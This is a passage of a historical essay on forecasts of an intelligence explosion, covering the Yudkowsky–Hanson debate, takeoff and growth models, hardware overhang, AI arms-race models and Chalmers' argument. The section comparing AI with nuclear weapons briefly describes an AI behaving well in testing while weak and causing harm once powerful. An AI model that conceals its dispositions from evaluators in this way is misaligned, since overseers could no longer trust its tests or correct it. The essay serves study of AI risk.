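Yudkowsky's theory concerned what he called optimisation, the search for rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Evolution does this slowly, and human thought does it much faster. Evolution produced brains, and brains produced science, but these products had almost never changed the process that made them. A new kind of cat doesn't alter how natural selection works, and inventing calculus didn't rewire Newton's brain. In an AI that could rewrite its own program, no part of the optimising process would be fixed.

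Yudkowsky described several ways in which steady effort can produce sudden progress. In a cascade, one development opens the way to others, as when farming led to trade, trade to records of debts, and records to writing. In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back into it, as in Fermi's nuclear pile. An insight, such as calculus, makes a whole class of problems easier at once. Recursion happens when an AI improves the part of itself that does the improving. For example, an AI that finds a better way to store and retrieve memories can adopt that method and use its better memory on the next problem. He also included "magic", meaning tricks that a cleverer mind would find and that nobody today can imagine.

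Recursion was the most important of these to his case. He compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so the total *y* grows in a straight line with time *t*. Someone who buys more bonds with it earns interest on the interest. In general, progress that depends only on time,

y = f(t),

becomes progress whose speed depends on how far it has already gone:

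dy/dt = f(y)

For the bond, y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential growth, y = e^(mt). Human technology had already grown exponentially or faster while human brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect growth to follow the same curve once technology improved the brains as well.

Self-improvement can also run out. Yudkowsky's example was a program that speeds up other programs. Run on itself, it becomes 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for further improvements. The next two versions are 24% and 24.8% faster than the original, and no later version passes 25%. EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb and even the rules for revising them. It became champion at a space-war game, but after a while it stopped finding improvements.

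Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall like EURISKO or explode. A gradual takeoff would need returns that diminished at exactly the right rate, and he compared this to flying through a keyhole.

The equations alone don't show that the keyhole is narrow. If dy/dt = √y, for example, progress grows with the square of time, so it neither stalls nor explodes. Yudkowsky thought a real AI would improve too unevenly for him to solve the equations for it, but he claimed that its progress was unlikely to match a human timescale. This claim relied on his reading of evolution, in which better brains had not become ever harder to find.

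### Whose model of the past to trust

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well when a new case resembles many old ones. Engineers can also calculate the path of the first moon rocket, because they understand each part of the problem precisely. For something new that nobody understands so well, he recommended a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes and drawing only rough conclusions. For example, a chemist who knows how hemlock affects nerves could predict that it will kill Socrates, even without knowing that it has killed other people.

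Hanson objected that everything is new in some respects and that forecasters have to choose between simplified descriptions. Hundreds of economists had spent decades testing their descriptions, while Yudkowsky had invented his own. Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's against history. If changes to the process of optimisation matter most, then sex, writing and science should coincide with the great accelerations in the record of growth. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was little help to farmers. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to measure how fast new designs appear, which may not show up in the number of people or goods. If so, Hanson's data don't count against the theory, but as Hanson pointed out, the theory also has less evidence in its favour.

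In 2013 Yudkowsky connected his objection with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a pattern in past data may disappear when a government changes its policy. For years, high inflation had tended to accompany low unemployment. When governments accepted more inflation in the hope of creating jobs, workers and firms came to expect it, and the pattern broke down. A forecaster therefore needs a model of the behaviour that produced the pattern.

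Yudkowsky argued that all past growth had come from human brains running at a constant speed. Moore's law, for example, describes a regular doubling of computing power. If the engineers were themselves programs running on the newest chips, and a doubling took them 18 months, the next would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the whole infinite series three years. Yudkowsky had described this scenario in 1996, and by 2008 he considered it naive as a forecast, partly because factories would slow the doublings. But it does show why the 18-month figure can't be assumed to hold once the engineers speed up along with the chips.

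The Lucas critique gives a reason to distrust the old growth curve but no way to predict what will replace it. Growth might speed up, or it might slow as the easy discoveries run out. To predict an explosion, Yudkowsky still needed his own untested account of how minds improve.

Hanson's models also had gaps. In his paper on an economy with machine workers, the workers become cheaper, but Yudkowsky found no discussion of what happens if they think faster than people. Hanson answered that simple models use one number for total labour, which combines the number of workers with how fast each one thinks. Yudkowsky thought this hid the main issue, because a hundred times as many programmers can't do what one team could do in a hundred times as long.

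### Knowledge, design and copying

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. After EURISKO, Lenat decided that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and he started Cyc, a project to enter millions of common-sense facts by hand. Hanson found this plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless, because a program can store the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" without knowing anything about Paris, just as a chimpanzee could be taught to hold up those words on signs without understanding them. He thought capability depended on the machinery that gives words their meaning.

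If a few discoveries about that machinery are enough, a small team might make them and keep them secret, but if a mind needs a vast stock of knowledge, the team would do better to trade with others. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade what they had learned. Two programs that see the same apple form different internal concepts of it, so neither can use the other's concept directly. Researchers in 2008 also rarely reused in one program what another had learned. Hanson replied that new technologies always begin in a confusing variety of forms and are later standardized.

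Yudkowsky also argued that even if thousands of AIs exchanged improvements with each other, this would not save humanity, because people could not install the improvements in their own brains. Hanson was less worried, because humans would own land and businesses whose value would rise as fast as the economy, and because machines that trade with people have little reason to fight them. On his view, a spread-out takeoff is safe only as long as the machines keep respecting human property.

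In 2011 the two debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the leaders of an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson attached little importance to the swing. He now thought the key question was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would turn out to be, since one team might leap ahead if there were a few big ones left to find.

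### The record since 2008

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Large language models contain far more knowledge than Cyc ever did, and they acquired it from data using a fairly general method. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into a well-designed program. An early sign of what such methods could do came in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, while Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task. Language models are much broader, but they learn from human writing, and Hanson had also said that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

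The way companies built these models counts against Yudkowsky, who was as dismissive of neural networks in the debate as he had been in 2006, when he answered "emphatically not" to a question about whether he was using them. In 2008 he criticised a plan to raise enough money for a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network on it. AI companies have done something close to that, and their models kept improving as they added data and computing power, without the deep theory of intelligence that he thought researchers would need. He also suspected that a well-designed mind could run on a desktop computer. He may still be right, but the first capable systems needed data centres that no small, secret team could afford. His older worry about building minds without understanding them has held up better, and in their 2025 book he and Soares describe modern AI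 as grown rather than crafted.

Hanson has so far been right that the gains would spread. Several companies have models of similar ability, and competitors tend to match an advance within months. Designs have also converged, with almost all leading language models based on the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers also train one model on another's output, a practical way of trading what a model has learned. This could change if AI took over most of the research at one company and that company stopped sharing the results.

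Yudkowsky listed some outcomes that would count against his view. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it remained unable to improve itself, which is roughly what happened. He also said that such an AI should not keep improving smoothly past very clever humans without an intelligence explosion. Models have now passed that level in some fields, and no explosion has followed. But AI agents have only recently begun to do a substantial part of AI research, and he expected the main discontinuity to come when they could do all of it.

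Yudkowsky returned to the question of speed in late 2021, in a written exchange with Christiano that MIRI published. Christiano also believed that AI might take over the world, but he expected weaker systems to transform the economy before stronger ones arrived. He had earlier proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubled within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought the economy might look fairly ordinary until near the end.

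Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find near-term predictions on which they differed. One was whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level. The result is mild evidence for Yudkowsky, who had given it about twice the probability. It shows that progress in mathematics was faster than Christiano expected, but it doesn't show one project pulling far ahead of the rest, because two companies reached that level in the same month.

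It is too early to judge Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode. *Testing My Growth Model* repeats that it should arrive "within a century or so" and take about five years. Growth has been slower than on the curve he preferred, which implies that the economy would double about every 13 years in the early twenty-first century. According to Open Philanthropy, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. No one has yet emulated a human brain, which Hanson expected to happen before programmers wrote an AI directly.

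## Explicit models of timelines, speed and rivalry, 2009 to 2013

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly in words, so it was often hard to tell which assumption divided them. Between 2009 and 2013, other researchers at the Singularity Institute and FHI built small formal models of when human-level AI would arrive, how abruptly it would take off and how rivalry between its builders would affect safety. They had almost no data to fit the models to, and used them mainly to work out what given assumptions implied.

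### The Uncertain Future

The Uncertain Future was a web application that let people make their own AI forecasts. The Singularity Institute did most of the work on it in the summer of 2008 and announced its release in December 2009. As Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) describe in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, users drew a probability distribution for each of several factors, such as how long Moore's law would last, how much computation it would take to model a brain, and whether a nuclear war or some other disaster would interrupt research. The program then showed the timeline their answers implied. Expert opinions appeared beside the questions, so users could borrow an estimate for a subject they knew nothing about, such as nuclear war.

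The combined answer can differ a good deal from a best guess. Suppose a user thinks that computers must become a thousand, a million or a billion times more powerful to run a human-level AI, and considers the three figures equally likely. Computing power now doubles every two years, but the user sees an even chance that after 20 years it will double only every four years. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, so the wait is 20 years with probability 1/3, 40 years with probability 1/6, 60 years with probability 1/3 and 100 years with probability 1/6. Taking the middle figure and assuming that Moore's law continues gives a forecast of 40 years, which has a one in six chance of being right.

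The application used a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram with arrows to each variable from the variables that directly influence it, together with the probabilities of the variable's values given the values of those influences. In the continuous-time version, a variable can change state at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current states of the variables that influence it. For example, a major war might break out at a rate of 1% a year, and progress in computer chips might stall at a rate of 2% a year in peacetime and 50% a year after a war. If the rate of war λ is constant, the probability of no war within *t* years is e^(−λt), so the chance of a war within 50 years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. The net combines all the rates to give probabilities for whole histories.

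Rayhawk and colleagues wanted an alternative to the usual writing about the future of AI, in which each well-known futurist described one scenario. They complained that Kurzweil had given ranges of dates without attaching probabilities. Because of the conjunction fallacy, such scenarios seem more likely than they are. A scenario with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about a 33% chance of happening in full. It is still the most likely single scenario, since each version in which exactly one step fails has a probability of about 8%.

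Splitting a forecast into parts also helps people find out why they disagree. Two users with different timelines could compare their answers one by one and might find that they disagreed only about the brain.

Rayhawk and colleagues had decided in advance which variables to include and which influenced which, so users could change the numbers but not the diagram. They described the model as an early trial with many simplifications and hoped to add more variables later. They also pointed out that the same mathematics can represent decisions, which would let a user compare policies as well as predict what will happen.

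A model's fixed structure can matter more than any number a user enters, because choosing inputs carefully won't correct a wrong assumption built into the model. Sandberg's later statistical model of when brain emulation might become feasible gave a 50% chance of emulation before 2059, if emulation ever arrives, and a 10% chance before 2040. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected that Sandberg had assumed the cost of computing would soon stop falling and be nearly flat by about 2040.

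The application did not last. In the comments on the *LessWrong* post *The Uncertain Future*, one user complained that the boxes kept reverting to their old values, and another noted in 2013 that web browsers had almost entirely stopped running Java, the language the application was written in. Forecasters still use its method of breaking the question into parts and putting a distribution on each, though they now fit many of their models to data. The reliance on Moore's law has aged worst. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total computing power of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, largely because companies bought so many more of them, so a user who extrapolated Moore's law alone would have missed this growth.

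### Why a late takeoff might be more abrupt

Many early forecasts assumed that AI would follow soon after sufficiently powerful computers. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, observed that AI programs tended to improve as fast as researchers got better machines, and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the general form of this argument:

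1. Within several decades, processing power greater than that of the human brain will be inexpensive. (Extrapolation from Moore's law.)
2. Once it is inexpensive, programmers will probably write human-level AI within two decades. (Assumption.)
3. So human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. (Follows from the other two.)

Critics usually dispute the second step, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program it. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Sandberg examined how far improvements in hardware had advanced AI. Sandberg summarised their findings in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Faster machines had clearly improved chess programs, computer vision and text processing. But computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement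 in AI. Better software often seemed to produce bigger improvements than better hardware did.

They suspected that AI still required a few rare ideas, each of which depended on earlier ones. Hiring more researchers would not speed up progress proportionally, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. If so, hardware might be good enough long before the software was. Hanson had raised this possibility in 1994, in *If Uploads Come First*.

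Suppose that computing power doubles every two years. If the software is ready as soon as the hardware is, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford. They can run one copy at first, two after two years, and about a thousand after 20 years. If the software arrives 20 years after the hardware, the same budget buys 2^(20/2) = 1,024 times as much computing power as the AI needs, so the builders can run about a thousand copies on the first day. If the program can be spread across many chips, they might instead run one copy a thousand times faster, which would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

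Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". They concluded that the pace of new hardware would at first limit an early takeoff, while a late one could be very sudden. On this argument, a later arrival leaves less time to react, even though people who are pessimistic about software often take comfort from the idea that AI is a long way off. Sandberg thought it would be hard to argue coherently for an intelligence explosion that was both late and smooth.

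Sandberg admitted that the policies that followed were unattractive. One was to slow down Moore's law, which hardly anyone would want. Another was to work on the software now, so that it arrived before a hardware surplus built up, but if that were easy someone would have done it. He also considered investing in scanning technology to speed up brain emulation, but if neuroscience turned out to be the obstacle, a hardware surplus would build up for emulations too.

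The two halves of the argument are in some tension, because the reasons for expecting a large surplus are also reasons to doubt how much it would achieve. If extra human researchers speed up progress so little, a thousand copies of an AI researcher won't produce a thousandfold speed-up either. Running one copy faster would help more with problems that need a long chain of thought, but experiments would still take time.

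The argument also treats hardware and software as separate causes of delay. Researchers find good algorithms partly by trying many of them on large computers, so an apparent shortage of ideas may be a shortage of computing power. If it is, software will tend to catch up as hardware improves, and a 20-year gap between them is unlikely.

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, has mostly supported this objection. Some of its central ideas were decades old before computers were powerful enough to make them work. Developers of the leading models have used nearly as much hardware as they could buy, so there was no thousandfold surplus of cheap hardware for the first capable program to use. Shulman and Sandberg expected a more gradual takeoff under these conditions.

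Deep learning creates a different surplus, which doesn't depend on a delay between hardware and software. It arises because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose a company spends three months training a model on 100,000 chips, and one copy of the finished model runs on ten. The company can then run 10,000 copies on the chips it already has. Shulman said in a later interview, published as *Carl Shulman*, that with twice as many computers, one can run two AI workers instead of one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully replace human AI researchers, companies will be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

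Recent growth also shortens the delay needed to produce an overhang of the original kind. At one doubling every seven months, a thousandfold increase takes just under six years instead of 20. World Commerce Review reports that the computation needed to train a model to a given level has also fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. But companies are buying chips at this rate because AI is already useful. In the late scenario that worried Shulman and Sandberg, AI has been disappointing for decades, so nobody would have a reason to buy so many chips.

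### Growth when workers can be copied

Economists usually assume that an economy can't manufacture labour. *Economic Implications of Software Minds* (Kaas, Rayhawk and colleagues, 2010) examined what happens when minds are software. The paper grew out of a project on endogenous growth, in which the economy itself produces the technology that makes it more productive. MIRI lists the paper among its papers from the conference where Shulman and Sandberg spoke.

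A standard growth equation shows why copying matters:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If K doubles while L stays the same, output rises by only 26%, so investment in capital alone has diminishing returns. If the owners can spend their profits on software workers as well as machines, K and L double together and output doubles too, so returns no longer diminish. An economy that added 8% a year to both would double about every nine years, even if A stayed constant.

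Technology adds a second feedback loop. Suppose that each doubling of this economy also raises its productivity by about 7%, because it now has more researchers:

dK/dt = 0.08 × K^1.1

Each doubling now takes about 7% less time than the last. The first takes a little over eight years, and the infinite series of doublings would finish in about 125 years. No real economy can become infinitely large, so the equation must stop applying at some point. But a small change to the exponent has turned steady growth into an explosion. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, similarly found that even small increasing returns tended to produce radical growth in the models he reviewed.

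This makes the models a weak basis for prediction, because nobody can measure the exponent precisely enough to tell which side of the threshold the economy would be on. They can also exaggerate growth by treating all labour as one quantity. If people must still do one-tenth of the work of making something at their usual speed, automating the rest can make the process at most ten times faster. AI systems in 2026 do many tasks that people used to do, but they can't yet replace workers throughout the economy, so nobody has observed the situation the equation describes.

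### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

If a takeoff could be sudden, governments might want to achieve one first. Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down, and others had replied that competition between countries would defeat such regulation, as it had defeated some efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman and Armstrong (2009) considered how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

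In an outline published in 2011, Shulman and Armstrong argued that a small lead could matter far more with AI than it had with nuclear weapons. The United States tested its first nuclear bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in 1949. The next three nuclear powers followed in 1952, 1960 and 1964. If an intelligence explosion made weapons research 50 times faster, a country that started six months before its rival would gain the equivalent of 25 years of research before the rival's own explosion began. That might be enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely, while a lead of one generation of weapons would not be.

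Developing AI might also be dangerous in itself. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely, so there is little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of global catastrophe. Shulman and Armstrong thought that an AI might behave well during testing, while it was weak, and cause great harm once it became powerful. A country in a hurry might also let its AIs run too fast for people to supervise. Everyone would share the risk of an accident, but the benefits would go mostly to the winner. The countries that took the risk least seriously would tend to pull ahead.

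Shulman and Armstrong concluded that countries had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find AI harder to control. A bomb needs rare materials and large specialised equipment, whereas they thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout a country. A government that cheated successfully might become too powerful for anyone to punish.

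Deep learning has made inspection look more practical than it did in 2011. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, usually in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and these are much easier to find than a few programmers. MIRI has since published papers on how to verify an international agreement on AI and how to halt dangerous development. But if the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a developer would need only 1/243 as much after five years. An agreement that limited only the largest data centres would then no longer cover some projects that it once would have covered.

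### Racing to the Precipice

The 2011 outline promised a mathematical model of a race to build AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published one. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI, and each has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

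c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Every team maximises its expected utility. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

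When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, its AI is now more dangerous, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

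In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway and has less to lose by taking a risk. A larger μ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

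| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capability or their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has little chance unless it takes risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team has to worry that the runner-up will overtake it. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 in capability and chooses a safety level of 0.9, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.6. At *e* = 1, trying to win cannot leave the runner-up worse off, so the leader must lower its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could not overtake it even with no precautions. At *e* = 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6.

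When μ and enmity are both low, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At *e* = 1 and μ = 10, for example, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust and favouring kinds of AI where cutting corners gives little advantage. They thought the field in 2013 was close to the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. The field has since moved towards the more dangerous cases. Companies can now predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model, and they publish test scores that rivals can compare with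 their own.

It doesn't follow that companies should keep their test results secret, because the model covers only knowledge of capability and assumes that teams already know exactly how dangerous their AI is. Real developers don't know this, and a developer that learned its system was more dangerous than it had thought might well slow down. Since every team in the model has the same accurate beliefs, the model also leaves out the problem Shulman and Armstrong raised in 2011, that the developers most optimistic about the risk will tend to lead.

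Another simplification is that the race has one finish line. Companies have released a long series of models and repeatedly overtaken one another, so they can learn from a rival's accident if it isn't catastrophic. A commenter on *LessWrong*, in *AI arms race*, also argued that teams need some safety to make an AI that works in the real world. If so, precautions don't always slow a team down. The argument holds for many ordinary faults, since customers won't pay for an unreliable product, but it applies less clearly to an AI that behaves well until it is powerful.

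The same commenter suggested adding a government regulator to the model. With five teams, full enmity and no knowledge of capability, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a regulator made all of them choose 0.9, every score would fall by the same amount and the same team would win, but the risk of disaster would drop from 60% to 10%. Every team would be better off on average. Each could still improve its own chances by secretly breaking the rule, so the regulator would need a way to check.

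## Arguments about the returns to intelligence, 2010 to 2013

The growth and race models of these years took as given how much more able an AI becomes by using its present ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky called this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Between 2010 and 2013, several writers tried to work out whether these returns would be large, using philosophical argument, the record of evolution and the history of computing.

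### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave Good's argument its first thorough treatment in a philosophy journal. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

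1. There will be AI before long. (He meant within centuries.)
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after. (Within decades.)
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, but each step of his argument holds only "absent defeaters", so a war, a ban or a lack of interest could prevent it. A critic who heard him give the argument as a talk complained, in an article for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that he refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper does define them, although its comparison with mice doesn't provide a way to measure intelligence.

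Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by an "extendible method", one they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Writing a learning program is probably extendible, since programmers can refine the program or run it on a bigger computer, while having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible.

The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence yields a proportional increase in the intelligence of what one can design. Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 and can design a machine at 110. If designers who are 10 points better can design machines that are 10 points better, the new machine can design one at 120, which can design one at 130, and the 25th generation reaches 350. If each machine is instead 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the second machine is at 121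 and the 25th generation passes 1,000. But if each step is half the size of the one before, no machine passes 120. Equal steps would eventually reach AI++, but they would amount to an explosion only if each generation also took less time than the last.

Chalmers thought the returns might be better than proportional. He argued that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on other people's mathematics and his computer was not a better designer than he was. Chalmers also tried to avoid relying on a single scale of intelligence. His argument required only some ability that increases itself, such as skill at designing AI, and other important abilities that increase along with it.

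In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the paper. He expressed "a mild disappointment" that none had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he considered the most promising place to resist the argument.

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguished faster thinking from greater intelligence. He imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world, running on computers that keep doubling in speed. Outsiders would see centuries of its history pass in an afternoon. The inhabitants would notice no change, and they could not solve any problem that had been beyond them before. Hutter called this a speed explosion. An intelligence explosion would require the minds to become better at solving problems. Vinge had made a similar point in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran for a thousand years.

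Speed alone could matter a great deal. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and Yudkowsky calculated that physics allows a mind to think at least a million times faster than a human brain. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, but it would have to wait for the results of any physical experiment. Yudkowsky guessed that extra speed is worth more than extra minds, and that a better design is worth more than either.

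### What evolution says about the difficulty of AI

Chalmers argued for his first premise partly on the grounds that evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, so engineers, who can plan ahead, can probably produce it too. Moravec had compared machine intelligence to flight, which birds and bats showed to be possible long before people managed it. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguished two versions of the evolutionary argument and found a problem with both.

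In one version, programmers repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take by assuming that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and multiplying the total by ten to allow for other animals. To simulate these 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. (The figures they list imply a lower limit of about 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶, and a century of Moore's law would multiply that by only about 10¹⁵. Much of natural selection also acted on traits like immune systems, which programmers could skip, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

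The other version of the argument is only that if evolution found intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will find some way to solve it. Later progress in AI fits this version better, since developers trained today's language models on human writing, using a minute fraction of the computing power in the estimate.

Both versions assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Suppose instead that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Every intelligent species would still find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, because the other planets have no one to observe that it didn't. This observation selection effect means we may learn nothing from our own existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

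Whether it does depends on how one should form self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about which observer one is, or where and when one lives. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

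Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample of all the observers in some class, such as all human beings. If the coin lands heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it lands tails, only 1% of people are. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. There are 100 times as many people on tails, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

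The same disagreement affects the argument about evolution. Under SSA, if the reference class is all intelligent beings, every member will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether that is easy or hard, so our existence is no evidence either way. Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because easy evolution would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard hypothesis is false. Many people will see this as a reason to doubt SIA. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are.

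Those who prefer SSA need evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort, and other animals can provide it, because the effect guarantees that we will find intelligence only among our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants are also intelligent. Basic animal intelligence therefore can't be very hard to evolve from a simple nervous system, unless the worm already had some rare feature that made it possible. But nervous systems of this kind may have evolved only once, so their origin could still have been extraordinarily lucky.

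The timing of evolution gives another clue. Call a step in evolution "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence, then on the rare planets that complete them all, the probability that they do so within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is

*f* ⁿ

Humans appeared when the Earth had used up about 80% of its habitable period. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, 0.8⁷ or 21% of the planets that succeeded would finish that early. If it took a hundred, about one in five billion would. So there were probably few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The timing doesn't limit how improbable each step was, so a single extremely improbable step would fit just as well. But if that step came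 before the first nervous systems, engineers may not have to repeat it.

### "Evidence and Import" and Hanson's reply

The evolutionary argument is about whether people can build human-level AI, and it doesn't show what would happen afterwards. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, addressed both questions in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They wrote it for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited, and it has almost the same title as an earlier outline by Salamon and Bostrom. They made three claims:

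1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will produce vastly superhuman AI.
3. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, but a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

For the second claim, they relied largely on a list of advantages that a digital mind would have over a brain:

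- It could be much larger, because it doesn't have to fit in a skull.
- Signals inside it could travel far faster than the roughly 100 metres a second that nerves manage.
- It could carry out billions of steps in sequence each second, while a brain has time for only about a hundred.
- It could copy itself, with all its skills, in the time it takes to copy a file.
- It could edit its own program and test the result.
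- Its copies could all share the same goals, and so waste no effort on conflicts with one another.
- Its designers could leave out the biases that distort human reasoning.

AI companies already run many copies of the same language model. Editing has been harder, because even the developers understand little of what happens inside a large neural network. Language models also pick up human biases from human writing. The seven advantages on the list are reasons to think that AI can exceed human ability, which is a weaker claim than that each improvement will lead to another at least as large. A machine with all seven might be far better than any person and still make further progress only slowly.

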